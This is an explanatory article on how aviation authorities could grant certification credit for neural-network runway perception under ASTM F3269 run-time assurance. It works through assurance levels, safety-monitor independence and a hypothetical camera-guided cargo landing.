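# Certification credit for neural perception under ASTM F3269 run-time assurance

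## Why neural perception is hard to certify and what run-time assurance offers

ASTM F3269 is a standard for using *run-time assurance* (RTA) on aircraft that contain a function too complex to certify conventionally. The complex function flies the aircraft while a *safety monitor* checks it for misbehaviour. If the monitor detects any, it switches control to a simpler *recovery function*. Only the monitor and the recovery function have to go through conventional certification. ASTM International published the first edition in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and has since revised it.

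Neural networks that interpret camera images are natural candidates for run-time assurance. Such a network can estimate where a runway is from images alone, but its developers cannot produce the evidence that aviation authorities expect of flight software. To fly one, an applicant (the company seeking approval) needs *certification credit*, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence or a design feature satisfies a certification requirement. Credit is always for something specific, so an authority might credit a monitor with catching a certain kind of failure but give no credit to the network it monitors.

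### How an authority grades a system

An applicant for certification first works out how each function of the aircraft could fail, then grades each resulting *failure condition* by its effect on the aircraft and on people. For large transport airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the grades, and the average probability per flight hour it tolerates for each, in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The grade also determines the *development assurance level* (DAL), a letter from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. For software, *DesCert* (2022) lists the level that corresponds to each grade.

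| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
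| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The FAA treats the probabilities as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. A "single" failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of each other, so the failure of two components from a common cause counts as one. The transport-airplane rule would not cover an uncrewed cargo aircraft, and the authority certifying that aircraft may choose different numbers, but the principle still applies that failures with worse consequences must be rarer and the development process stricter.

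Probabilities suit parts that wear out, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers traditionally caught such mistakes by inspection and exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that this approach is inadequate for complex or highly integrated systems, either because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in or because the number of tests is impractical. These systems instead require *development assurance*, which is all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how much of that work the authority expects.

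A rule states what an aircraft must achieve. A *means of compliance* is a method the authority accepts for showing that the aircraft achieves it, and there can be more than one. The FAA describes its own circulars as acceptable means but not the only ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position on software in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), which lets an applicant propose an alternative if it meets the requirements, gives an equivalent level of software safety and receives the agency's approval. An applicant with a neural network has to use this option or a similar one.

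### The evidence behind ordinary flight software

The usual means of compliance for software is DO-178C, a guidance document that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities that can meet them and the evidence that shows they have been met. It contains little explanation of why meeting the objectives should make software safe, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*.

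At Level D, the least demanding level with any objectives, the reconstructed argument claims that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine the requirements that system designers allocated to the software, and that the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements. A separate argument, about planning, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, justifies confidence that the evidence for both claims is adequate. Level C adds low-level requirements and a software architecture between the high-level requirements and the code. Levels B and A add stricter verification, including checks by people independent of the developers.

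In practice this produces a chain of documents. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the example of an autopilot's altitude-hold function, where one system-level requirement breaks down in stages into low-level requirements that a programmer can implement directly. *Traceability* means that a reviewer can follow this chain from the requirement down to the code and its tests, and from any piece of code back up to the requirement that justifies it.

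Testing then follows the requirements. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists, among other topics from DO-178C, tests for normal inputs, robustness tests for abnormal ones, and *structural coverage analysis*. For the analysis, engineers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code the tests exercise. At Level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Any unexercised code needs an explanation. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement, in which case it performs a function nobody intended. Combined with traceability, coverage is the main evidence that the software does nothing beyond its requirements.

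Holloway and Graydon also observe that the whole structure depends on system requirements and a safety assessment that come from outside DO-178C. The software process can show that code matches its requirements, but it cannot correct requirements that were wrong to begin with.

### What a trained network cannot supply

A network that locates a runway breaks this chain near the top. A system requirement is easy enough to write, for example that the estimated position must lie within a metre of the true one in all approved weather. But nobody can write the low-level requirements that define which patterns of pixels make a runway edge in rain at dusk, so developers train a network instead. They collect images with known answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its errors on those images are small. No requirement specifies any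 individual weight, so developers cannot trace the weights back to requirements.

Code coverage also provides little evidence that a network is sound. The program that executes a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition with a few simple thresholds, and a handful of images can exercise all of it. A badly trained network with the same layout would achieve the same coverage. Full coverage also does not exclude unintended function, because any such function is in the weights. For instance, a network might have come to rely on the dark tyre marks that aircraft leave around the centreline. It would perform well on every runway in its training set and fail on a freshly resurfaced one, and a review of the code would not reveal the problem. Developers can still apply DO-178C to the software that runs the network, but the learned function would still lack the necessary evidence.

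Skipping the chain and measuring how often the network fails would take an impractical amount of flight testing. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, of flight without a failure. For a hazardous condition, at 10⁻⁷, it takes around 3,400 years. The calculation also assumes that the test flights sample the same runways, light and weather as the service flights, which is doubtful for a camera.

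Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. One earlier group they cite reported that it could determine such rates for an aviation application but withheld the details of its method. They conclude that a learned component working alone might be acceptable where safety requirements are low, but is unlikely to be acceptable where they are moderate or higher. In the more demanding cases, assurance would have to come from the architecture around the component.

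### Using simplicity to control complexity

The architecture is older than the current interest in neural networks. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, wanted to replace a plant's control software without stopping the plant, and they demonstrated their *simplex architecture* on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, one of the co-authors, summarized the idea in the title of a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". A simple controller that engineers can verify backs up a high-performance one that they cannot, and takes over when needed. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the high-performance one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, report that researchers at the US Air Force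 Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to the framework in 2013, that later projects added multiple recovery functions and developed safety cases for autopilots, and that the first edition of F3269 standardized the core of the framework in 2017.

RTA appeals to applicants because it shifts the burden of proof to the components that enforce the safety bounds. An unassured function can fly within those bounds even if its developers have no DO-178C artifacts to show. Nagarajan and colleagues contrast this with *design-time assurance*, in which every component needs evidence from its own development. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) add that the safety proof does not get harder as the complex function grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after every change. This saves considerable work on a network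 that its developers expect to retrain. However, they warn that RTA does not remove the need for some confidence in the complex function.

Hobbs and colleagues open with a May 2016 case in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In RTA terms, the pilot was the complex function. The system did not need to identify what had gone wrong with the pilot, and it did not rely on the pilot for the aircraft's altitude.

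That second condition is easy to overlook because the classic examples satisfy it trivially. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that is formally verified and a fast one that is not. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items of a list but never add, delete or alter one. When the fast program finishes, the guard checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Because the guard reads the list directly, the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

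In control systems, Sha points out, one often cannot tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but one can check whether the resulting state is one from which a simple controller can still keep the system stable. The Boeing 777 uses a version of this approach in service. Its newer, more complex control software should keep the aircraft within the range where a simpler controller, derived from the older 747, remains stable. But this kind of check requires knowing the aircraft's state. In the basic model of Hobbs and colleagues, the RTA mechanism takes the complex function's proposed command and the current state, and returns a command that is safe to execute. This works if the complex function is a controller and the state comes from trustworthy sensors, but if the complex function includes the perception that produces the state, the RTA mechanism no longer has a trustworthy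 state to use in its check.

### A landing by camera

A hypothetical uncrewed cargo aircraft lands by camera. On final approach, a neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline, and a controller steers to bring that estimate to zero. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. If it cannot, a recovery function flies a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The recovery function uses inertial data (from accelerometers and gyroscopes) and air data (airspeed and altitude from pressure sensors), so it does not depend on the camera or the network.

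Write *y* for the true offset in metres, positive to the right, and *ŷ* for the network's estimate. The two differ by the network's error *e*:

*ŷ* = *y* + *e*

Suppose the designers give the safety monitor the only offset estimate on board, *ŷ*, and have it order a go-around when *ŷ* approaches 10 m on either side. This works well while the network is accurate. If a gust or a controller fault pushes the aircraft 9 m to the right, *ŷ* is about 9 m and the monitor orders a go-around.

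If the network develops a steady error of +12 m, perhaps because it has locked on to the edge of a taxiway, the controller steers until *ŷ* is zero. At that point *y* is −12, so the aircraft is 12 m left of the centreline and 2 m outside its limit. The monitor also receives a reading of zero, as it would on a perfect approach, so nothing triggers the recovery function, even though that function and its sensors are working. Anyone who wants certification credit for this arrangement has to explain what the monitor checks if it gets the offset from the network.

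## What ASTM F3269 asks of an applicant

Under F3269, RTA components may not use unassured data directly, and an offset from a neural network is unassured. However, the input manager may accept unassured data, check it and output assured data for the other components. Whether the network's offset can reach the safety monitor therefore depends on what the standard requires the input manager to check.

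The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM sells the full 21-page text for $104, but a free preview includes the definitions and all 32 numbered requirements. ASTM (2026) still lists F3269-21 in the May 2026 contents of its aircraft standards volume. ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness*, a list of the responsible subcommittee's work, shows proposed revisions to eight of its 17 active standards, but none to F3269.

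### The components and their duties

The *larger system* is whatever contains the RTA system and has to stay safe. It supplies the RTA system with data and acts on its output. It could be a whole aircraft or only the propulsion system, and Nagarajan and colleagues leave the choice to the applicant, in cooperation with the authority. The larger system is in a *safe state* while it stays within acceptable limits. In the camera landing, the larger system is the aircraft, and the 10 m limit is a *predefined bound*. If the aircraft crosses that bound, the RTA system has failed, even if every component worked as designed.

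ASTM allows the complex function to be any combination of hardware and software that has not gone through accepted design assurance, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products. The applicant decides where the function begins and ends. On the cargo aircraft, it includes the network and the steering controller because a go-around replaces both, and its output is a steering command. If it included only the network, its output would be an offset, and the recovery function would have to supply an assured offset instead.

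Some image processing can also stay inside the boundary. Fenn and colleagues describe a design in which a separate function performs only the input operations that high assurance depends on. Routine steps such as normalising the data then belong to the complex function and need less assurance.

Each of the 32 numbered requirements applies either to the RTA system as a whole or to one of its four assured components: the input manager, the safety monitor, the RTA switch and the recovery function. None concerns how developers build the complex function.

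The input manager supplies assured data to the safety monitor and the recovery function. The safety monitor continuously checks for behaviour that indicates the larger system will leave its safe state. It can consist of several monitors, such as one for sideways offset and one for descent rate. It then needs an *arbitrator* to resolve conflicts between them, because the safety monitor may select only one function at a time.

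The RTA switch connects the selected function to the larger system. Only the safety monitor makes that selection, and the output must always come from exactly one source. The recovery function may use only assured data, must keep its output within the predefined bounds, and must have that output available when the monitor selects the function. On the cargo aircraft, the go-around software would normally run throughout the approach so that a command is always ready.

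The monitor must also be able to return control to the complex function, although ASTM accepts that this may not always be possible or desirable. After a go-around, for example, the monitor could return control of the cargo aircraft to the camera system for a second approach. It would need evidence that the complex function was working again, and if its only input were *ŷ*, that evidence would come from the network itself.

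### An offset estimate from camera to control surface

In the earlier example, a gust pushes the aircraft 9 m to the right, beyond the *trigger threshold*, the tighter limit at which the monitor must act. The network correctly estimates the 9 m offset from a camera image. Inside the complex function, the steering controller turns this estimate into a command to bank left and sends the command to the RTA switch.

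A copy of the estimate goes to the input manager, which first performs *data conditioning*. It confirms that the value is a number, arrived on time and lies within a range the designers have set. It then checks the estimate for consistency with other data, attaches information about its quality, such as its accuracy and age, and passes everything to the safety monitor.

The monitor compares the 9 m with its trigger threshold and selects the recovery function. By then the recovery function has computed a climb command from inertial and air data that also came through the input manager. The switch disconnects the steering command and sends the climb command to the flight controls, which move the control surfaces.

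The network's estimate can therefore affect the aircraft through both the steering command and the monitor's decision. The steady +12 m error makes the estimate wrong in both cases. The zero that reaches the input manager is a valid number, on time and well within range, so data conditioning cannot catch the error. Only the consistency check could prevent the false zero from reaching the monitor.

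### When unassured data becomes assured

ASTM defines *dynamic consistency* as a check of independently measured variables against each other, using known models of behaviour. On the cargo aircraft, one such model is that the offset can change only as fast as the aircraft moves sideways. If the subscripts 1 and 2 denote two successive images, the change in the network's estimate is

*ŷ*₂ − *ŷ*₁ = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

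Inertial sensors independently measure *y*₂ − *y*₁, the distance the aircraft actually moved. Suppose the network suddenly locks on to a taxiway edge and its estimate jumps by 12 m in a tenth of a second. The aircraft would have to be moving sideways at 120 m/s to match that jump, so the input manager can reject the estimate.

But if the network has followed the taxiway edge since the first image, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are equal and cancel, so the estimate passes the check no matter how large the error is. An error that grows slowly enough could also pass, because inertial measurements drift too. To catch these cases, the input manager would need an independent measurement of the offset itself, not only of how it changes.

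The standard's examples of consistency checking are much weaker than its definition. One checks that a compass sensor's heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. Others look for communication errors, such as invalid message frames or incorrect parity. These checks find corrupted data but would miss a wrong value that looks plausible, and most need no independent measurement. An applicant who followed only the examples might range-check the network's offset and consider the result assured.

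The definition should be given more weight than the illustrations. It refers readers to a technical report, *Developmental Pillars of Increased Autonomy for Aircraft Systems*. ASTM lists dynamic consistency checking and run-time assurance among that report's six topics. ASTM defines something as "assured" when sufficient evidence exists that it meets an acceptable level of rigour, so passing data through the input manager is not enough by itself. The applicant also needs evidence that the checks suit the ways in which this particular data can be wrong.

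The input manager may also improve data quality by voting among redundant measurements, combining data from several poor sensors into a better estimate, or deriving extra parameters as a sanity check. All of these could help with a camera-based offset if the aircraft can measure the same quantity another way.

The input manager must also output quality attributes for everything it supplies, and ASTM gives accuracy as an example. For a pressure sensor, the designers can take the accuracy from calibration. For the network, they might have an average error from test images, but this is a poor guide to the error on the present image. If the input manager labelled every estimate "accurate to 1 m" based on that average, the label would be false whenever the error exceeded 1 m, which is when the monitor needs a correct label.

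F3269 has no numbered requirement that the monitor's inputs be independent of the complex function. Instead, it addresses independence through its definition of dynamic consistency. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA memorandum for regulators and standards bodies, Brat and Pai (2023) explicitly recommend that conditions which cause the monitored system to fail must not also impair the monitor, and that the monitor be as independent of that system as possible. A monitor that reads only *ŷ* does not meet this recommendation, because the same taxiway edge misleads both the network and the monitor. The recovery function does meet the equivalent recommendation for backups, because the taxiway edge does not affect inertial or air data.

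### Watching the aircraft or the complex function

F3269 lets the safety monitor watch the behaviour of the larger system, the output of the complex function, the output of the RTA switch, or any combination of these. The main design choice is whether to monitor the larger system or the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a monitor of the larger system can enforce limits on, for example, altitude, speed or area of operation without looking at the complex function.

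On the cargo aircraft, a monitor on the complex function would check the steering commands. It could stop a faulty controller from banking steeply close to the ground. However, it would miss the network's +12 m error, because gentle commands are enough to steer the aircraft towards the wrong line.

A monitor that checks the aircraft's behaviour would check its offset from the centreline, which has to stay within bounds. This looks like the better choice for a perception error, but the monitor needs a source for the offset. If that source is the network, the monitor is checking an output of the complex function, even if the design documents describe the offset as aircraft behaviour. An assessor should therefore ask where each monitored quantity comes from before accepting the applicant's description of the monitor.

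While drafting the 2021 edition, the working group had not decided how the complex function's output should reach the other components. A diagram published at the time by Nagarajan and colleagues showed the output going directly to both the safety monitor and the RTA switch. This appeared to conflict with the rule that RTA components should not use unassured data directly, and the group was discussing whether to route one or both connections through the input manager.

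In the published edition, when the monitor watches the complex function, that function's output reaches the monitor through the input manager but still goes straight to the switch. ASTM does not explain this difference. A plausible reason is that the monitor alone determines what the switch selects, so the switch does not base any decision on the command it forwards.

This arrangement can keep an out-of-range command from reaching the monitor, because data conditioning can include adjusting a value to fit an allowed range. Suppose the complex function commands a 60-degree bank and the input manager reduces this to a permitted 30 degrees before passing it on. The monitor would receive an acceptable command while the switch sent the original one to the flight controls. According to an ASTM note, the checks should maintain the output's "behavioral attributes". Nagarajan and colleagues also stress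 that the input manager should not change the output. It can flag the 60-degree command as out of range, but it must still pass that command to the monitor unchanged.

An applicant does not have to build the input manager as a separate unit. Nagarajan and colleagues allow designers to put its functions inside the other RTA components, as long as unassured data cannot corrupt them. The published edition also lets designers distribute functions across hardware and software as they wish. An assessor may therefore have to look for the checks in several places.

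### Turning the standard into requirements for an aircraft

F3269 describes an architecture that applicants adapt to their own aircraft. To comply, an applicant uses the standard to write requirements for the particular RTA system, then includes them in the specification of the larger system, which for the cargo aircraft is the whole aircraft. The applicant then verifies and validates the requirements using accepted engineering practices.

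Requirement IM-003 requires the input manager to perform dynamic consistency checking on all data. For the cargo aircraft, this might become a requirement to reject the network's offset whenever it differs by more than a stated distance from one measured by an *independent source*. An independent source is a sensor and its processing that share neither the camera nor the network. The aircraft's specification would contain the distance and the time allowed for the check. Engineers could then feed the input manager matching and conflicting offsets and confirm that it accepts and rejects the right ones.

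Verification shows that the system meets its requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are the right ones. An applicant could require the monitor to order a go-around whenever the estimated offset *ŷ* passes the trigger threshold. The monitor could pass every test of this requirement and the aircraft could still land 12 m off the centreline, because *ŷ* can be wrong. Only validation would reveal that the requirement should have referred to the true offset.

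In F3269, "shall" marks a requirement for compliance, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option. Most of the design advice uses "should", including the advice to keep the rate of false alarms acceptable, prevent rapid switching back and forth between functions, and avoid using RTA to make up for a poor complex function. An applicant could ignore this last point and still comply with the letter of F3269. One numbered requirement, RF-003, also uses "should", so the standard recommends but does not require that a recovery function inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output.

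ASTM states that its "shall" statements contain enough detail to define compliance, such as threshold values or test methods. This is hard to accept for requirement IM-003, which gives no threshold, test method or minimum number of independent measurements. The applicant has to propose these, so two applicants could claim compliance with checks of very different strength.

Brat and Pai compared their own recommendations with F3269-21 and restated several of its requirements. Their numbering and wording do not always match the published standard, so anyone who cites a requirement should take it from the standard itself.

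| Number in F3269-21 | Published requirement | Brat and Pai's version |
|---|---|---|
| RTAS-001 | Develop RTA components to the assurance level in the larger system's specification | Similar, but numbered RTAS-002 and tied to the system safety analysis |
| RTAS-002 | Develop all the RTA components and interfaces that the standard lists | No restatement |
| RTAS-004 | Prevent adverse transients when the output changes source | Also covers timing, latency and stability |
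| RTAS-005 | Determine the RTA coverage by the standard's process | The RTA system fully implements the desired coverage |
| IM-004 | The input manager outputs the safety monitor's inputs | The input manager outputs *assured* data for those inputs |
| RF-002 | The recovery function's output is available at the time of selection | The same |
| RS-002 and RS-003 | The selected function is the only source of RTA output, and there is always exactly one source | Both combined as RS-003 |

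The difference in IM-004 matters most for a camera-based landing. The published requirement does not contain the word "assured", but the standard separately defines the safety monitor's inputs as the minimum set of assured data the monitor needs. Someone who read the requirement alone might think the input manager could forward the network's offset unchecked. Together, the two passages impose the obligation that Brat and Pai describe. These authors note that a monitor may in general receive both trusted and untrusted inputs, and cite F3269 as an architecture in which it receives only trusted ones.

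Brat and Pai also disagree with F3269 on two points. They think developers must still assure a complex function inside an RTA system, because the authority must be satisfied with the integrated system and because this assurance adds a layer of defence. They see ASTM's advice against poor complex functions as consistent with this view, since judging whether a design is poor requires some assurance objectives. They add that complex functions based on machine learning raise assurance problems that RTA has not solved.

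F3269 and Brat and Pai also differ on how much a standard should prescribe. F3269 requires a particular technique, dynamic consistency checking, while Brat and Pai recommend broad classes of technique, such as formal methods, and leave applicants and regulators to decide what is sufficient. Brat and Pai's approach is more flexible, but for neural perception the ASTM requirement gives an assessor a specific reason to ask which independent measurement supports the network's output.

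### How the 2021 edition changed the rules

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) is a public redline that marks the changes from the first edition, published in 2017. In the first edition, the input manager was a function or device that integrated sensor data and monitored the state of the sensors. The 2021 edition made it responsible for accepting unassured data and producing assured data, and added the definition of dynamic consistency.

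The first edition of ASTM F3269 classed hardware and software components as "pedigreed" if the manufacturer had enough evidence that they would operate within an acceptable level of risk, and "non-pedigreed" otherwise. The 2021 edition replaced "pedigreed" with "assured", which refers to the rigour of the evidence and can describe any entity, including data. Data from an unassured source can now become assured through checking, which raises the question of how much checking is enough.

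ASTM also changed its definition of a complex function. In 2017 the definition covered software that might make an uncrewed aircraft behave in ways that are difficult to predict. Since 2021 it has covered any function that lacks assurance, so a simple and predictable commercial product can qualify. A neural network that estimates runway position fits both definitions.

The first edition was written for a monitor that tracks the vehicle's state. The 2021 edition also allows monitoring of the complex function's output and adds rules for multiple monitors. It replaced the "vehicle management system", which received the commands in the 2017 architecture, with a more general "larger system", so applicants can use RTA for functions that do not fly the aircraft. The title no longer mentions uncrewed aircraft, and the scope now lists aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems as possible applications.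 A person may act as the complex function or the recovery function.

The revision removed some guidance from ASTM's 2017 edition, including advice to keep the recovery function's commands as simple as practicable and a warning that repeated recoveries during one mission might indicate a poorly performing complex function. The warning is still useful for a camera landing, because several go-arounds on the same approach could mean that the network does not recognise the runway. The revision also removed a statement that ASTM expected the practice to become an acceptable means of compliance, which is for the aviation authority to decide.

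Experience with the first edition may explain some of these changes. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace the standard to NASA's work on automatic collision avoidance and on an architecture with several safety monitors. When they applied the 2017 edition to an uncrewed aircraft, they replaced the standard's input manager with an "integrity manager" that checked the health and dynamic consistency of its inputs. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that this line of work influenced the new rules on multiple monitors and recovery functions.

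### The examples in the appendices

The 2021 edition has non-mandatory appendices with worked examples, including the ground collision avoidance system. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three others. In one, from the FAA, a machine-learning autopilot keeps learning in flight while the RTA system prevents unsafe manoeuvres. If the autopilot misbehaves, a recovery function takes over. As a second backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

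In another example, an experimental aircraft's controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from the model its designers used, and a human safety pilot serves as the recovery function. The third example comes from the German Aerospace Center's study of Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy), which considered cargo flights over sparsely populated areas. The RTA system enforces a *geofence*, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft crosses it, the system terminates the flight to keep the aircraft from continuing over a populated area.

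None of these three examples, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe them, involves perception. Two contain neural or other learned functions, but these control the aircraft and do not tell the monitor where the aircraft is. A geofence monitor needs only the aircraft's position, which ordinary navigation equipment can supply. An applicant with a camera-based landing system can copy the architecture from these examples but will have to work out how to assure an offset that comes from the complex function.

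## Choosing the assurance level and the credit to claim

An applicant who puts a network inside an RTA system can ask the authority for three different things, and engineers call all of them "credit". On the cargo aircraft, the applicant could claim that:

- the network may fly without any DAL evidence, because the RTA system bounds its effects (the *bounding claim*);
- developers may build the network to a lower DAL than the landing function needs, because the RTA system makes up the difference (the *reduced-DAL claim*);
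- the safety monitor may use the network's offset as assured data (the *assured-data claim*).

The evidence for the bounding claim all concerns components other than the network. The applicant has to show that the monitor detects every dangerous output in time, that the recovery function then keeps the aircraft safe, and that the network cannot disable either of them. Nothing is known about what the network might output, so the monitor has to handle any output, including wrong values that look plausible. The reduced-DAL claim needs the same evidence, plus development evidence for the network at the lower level, which is more work for the applicant but leaves the authority with less to take on trust.

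The assured-data claim is the hardest because it depends on the network's accuracy. A monitor that compares the network's estimate *ŷ* with its trigger threshold works only if *ŷ* is close to the true offset on the current image. The applicant therefore has to bound the network's error with the same rigour that the monitor requires. An applicant can make this claim without noticing by writing that the network needs no credit because a monitor bounds it, then giving that monitor *ŷ* as its only offset.

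### From the safety assessment to the level

ASTM requires RTA components to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the applicant first determines the DAL that the complex function's job requires, then gives the RTA components the same DAL. If the camera landing needs DAL A, so do the input manager, the safety monitor, the RTA switch and the recovery function.

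There is little dispute about this step. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues accept that RTA can lower the assurance level of the complex function, but they hold the monitor to the highest level the function requires. Brat and Pai base the RTA system's assurance on the worst effect the system is meant to prevent, and add that this assurance can never be lower than that of the system it monitors.

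The applicant has to grade the landing function before counting on the monitor, based on what would happen without it. Otherwise, the applicant would find that a monitored network can do little harm, and might wrongly conclude that its monitor needs little rigour.

Wrong output also has to be graded separately from lost output. The FAA's circular on small airplanes, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), gives typical grades for an autopilot. Losing the autopilot is minor if the pilot gets a warning and major otherwise. A malfunction is major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. Designers can therefore sometimes lower a grade by limiting how hard a function can push the controls. That would help little on the cargo aircraft, because gentle commands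 are enough to steer it off the runway along a wrong centreline.

### How far the network's level can drop

ARP4754A, SAE International's guideline on developing civil aircraft systems, provides the rules for assigning different assurance levels to components that protect each other. According to the FAA, the levels depend on the severity of the failure condition, the number of independent failure paths that lead to it, and the kind of independence between them. Functional independence means that the components implement different requirements, and design independence means that their hardware or software designs differ.

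Fenn and colleagues describe the usual result for conventional software: a DAL A monitor allows a DAL C complex function. They then apply current practice to a machine-learning function inside a DAL A "wrapper", which consists of the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. They find that the applicant must meet these conditions:

- Developers assure the complex function to at least DAL C, and the applicant takes credit for the architecture only once.
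- The RTA system correctly detects every failure condition of the complex function under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the complex function can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor from the complex function could in principle keep the monitor from failing, but they are unsure whether a machine-learning function can meet the other conditions.

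Their doubt about DAL C comes from the low-level requirements, which Level C still calls for and a network cannot supply. Dropping from Level A to Level C removes much of the work for conventional software but leaves the network's main problem unsolved. Level D needs only high-level requirements, which developers can at least test a network against. Torens and colleagues cite an earlier machine-learning design in which a DAL C monitor supervised two dissimilar DAL D components. That design avoids the problem, but it suits only a function that needs no more than DAL C.

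The detection condition is just as demanding, because the monitor must detect "every" failure condition. A monitor that catches most network failures may reduce risk considerably, but it does not meet this requirement. On the cargo aircraft, a monitor that reads only *ŷ* misses the steady +12 m error, so it gives no basis for lowering the network's level.

Under the rule that credit can be taken only once, an applicant cannot stack reductions. Suppose the applicant argues at aircraft level that the go-around protects against a faulty camera-guided landing, and lowers the whole camera system from DAL A to DAL C. Inside that system, a smaller RTA arrangement checks the network's offset before the steering controller uses it. The applicant might want to use this check to lower the network another two levels, to E, where DO-178C has no objectives. The network must stay at C, even though Nagarajan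 and colleagues allow RTA systems inside other RTA systems and the inner one may still make the aircraft safer.

These rules come from ARP4754A. SAE has since published ARP4754B, so an applicant should check the allocation against whichever revision the authority has accepted.

### Levels for smaller airplanes

The FAA sorts airplanes into four classes in its small-airplane circular, which it still lists as active. Each class has one assurance level for the *primary system*, which meets the requirements for a function, and another for any *secondary system*, which provides the same function redundantly.

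| Class | Typical airplane | Hazardous: primary / secondary | Catastrophic: primary / secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, 6,000 lb or less | C / D | C / C |
| II | Several piston engines, or turbine power, 6,000 lb or less | C / C | C / C |
| III | More than 6,000 lb | C / C | B / C |
| IV | Commuter airplane | B / C | A / B |

Where the circular and ARP4754A differ, the FAA gives the circular precedence. The levels for Classes I to III already include a reduction, so an applicant needs FAA approval to go lower. The FAA is more open to ARP4754A for Class IV, where the levels are higher. A function that contributes to a catastrophic condition stays at DAL C or above by either route.

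An uncrewed aircraft may not qualify for the lower levels, because the FAA based them on the accident record of small airplanes and on features, such as low stall speed, that help a pilot handle a failure. The circular also covers the airworthiness rule only up to a certain amendment. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, worked to a later amendment and planned to show compliance through industry consensus standards.

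A system can be secondary even if it is used most of the time. The FAA's example is an airplane that normally uses its electronic brakes because they perform better. Only its mechanical brakes meet all the requirements, so they are the primary system for certification. Peterson and colleagues use this example to justify classing an advanced control algorithm as secondary even though it flies the aircraft most of the time.

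It is harder to argue that the camera system is secondary on the cargo aircraft. A secondary system provides the same function as the primary one, but a go-around does not land the aircraft. The applicant would have to provide another assured means of landing or persuade the authority that the relevant function is to keep the aircraft within bounds during the approach.

### What a lower level saves

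Peterson and colleagues estimated the savings for a hypothetical electric air taxi with an automatic landing function. They assigned a low DAL to the landing algorithm and a high DAL to the monitor and to a simpler control mode for a trained pilot. The conventional approach took 880 software assurance activities and the RTA approach took 848, about 4 per cent fewer. For a stricter certification basis, the numbers were 1,024 and 983. Both approaches needed the same 110 activities at aircraft and system level.

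The savings could be much larger when developers change the algorithm later, because they do not have to verify the monitor again. For one hypothetical update, Peterson and colleagues estimated up to a sevenfold reduction in activities. However, counting activities gives small and large tasks equal weight. They also found that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, which could easily exceed a 4 per cent saving in a first certification.

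### Whether a bounded network still needs assurance

All of this assumes that the network needs some DAL. ASTM offers RTA for functions that lack the usual DO-178 evidence, whereas Brat and Pai would still require developers to assure those functions.

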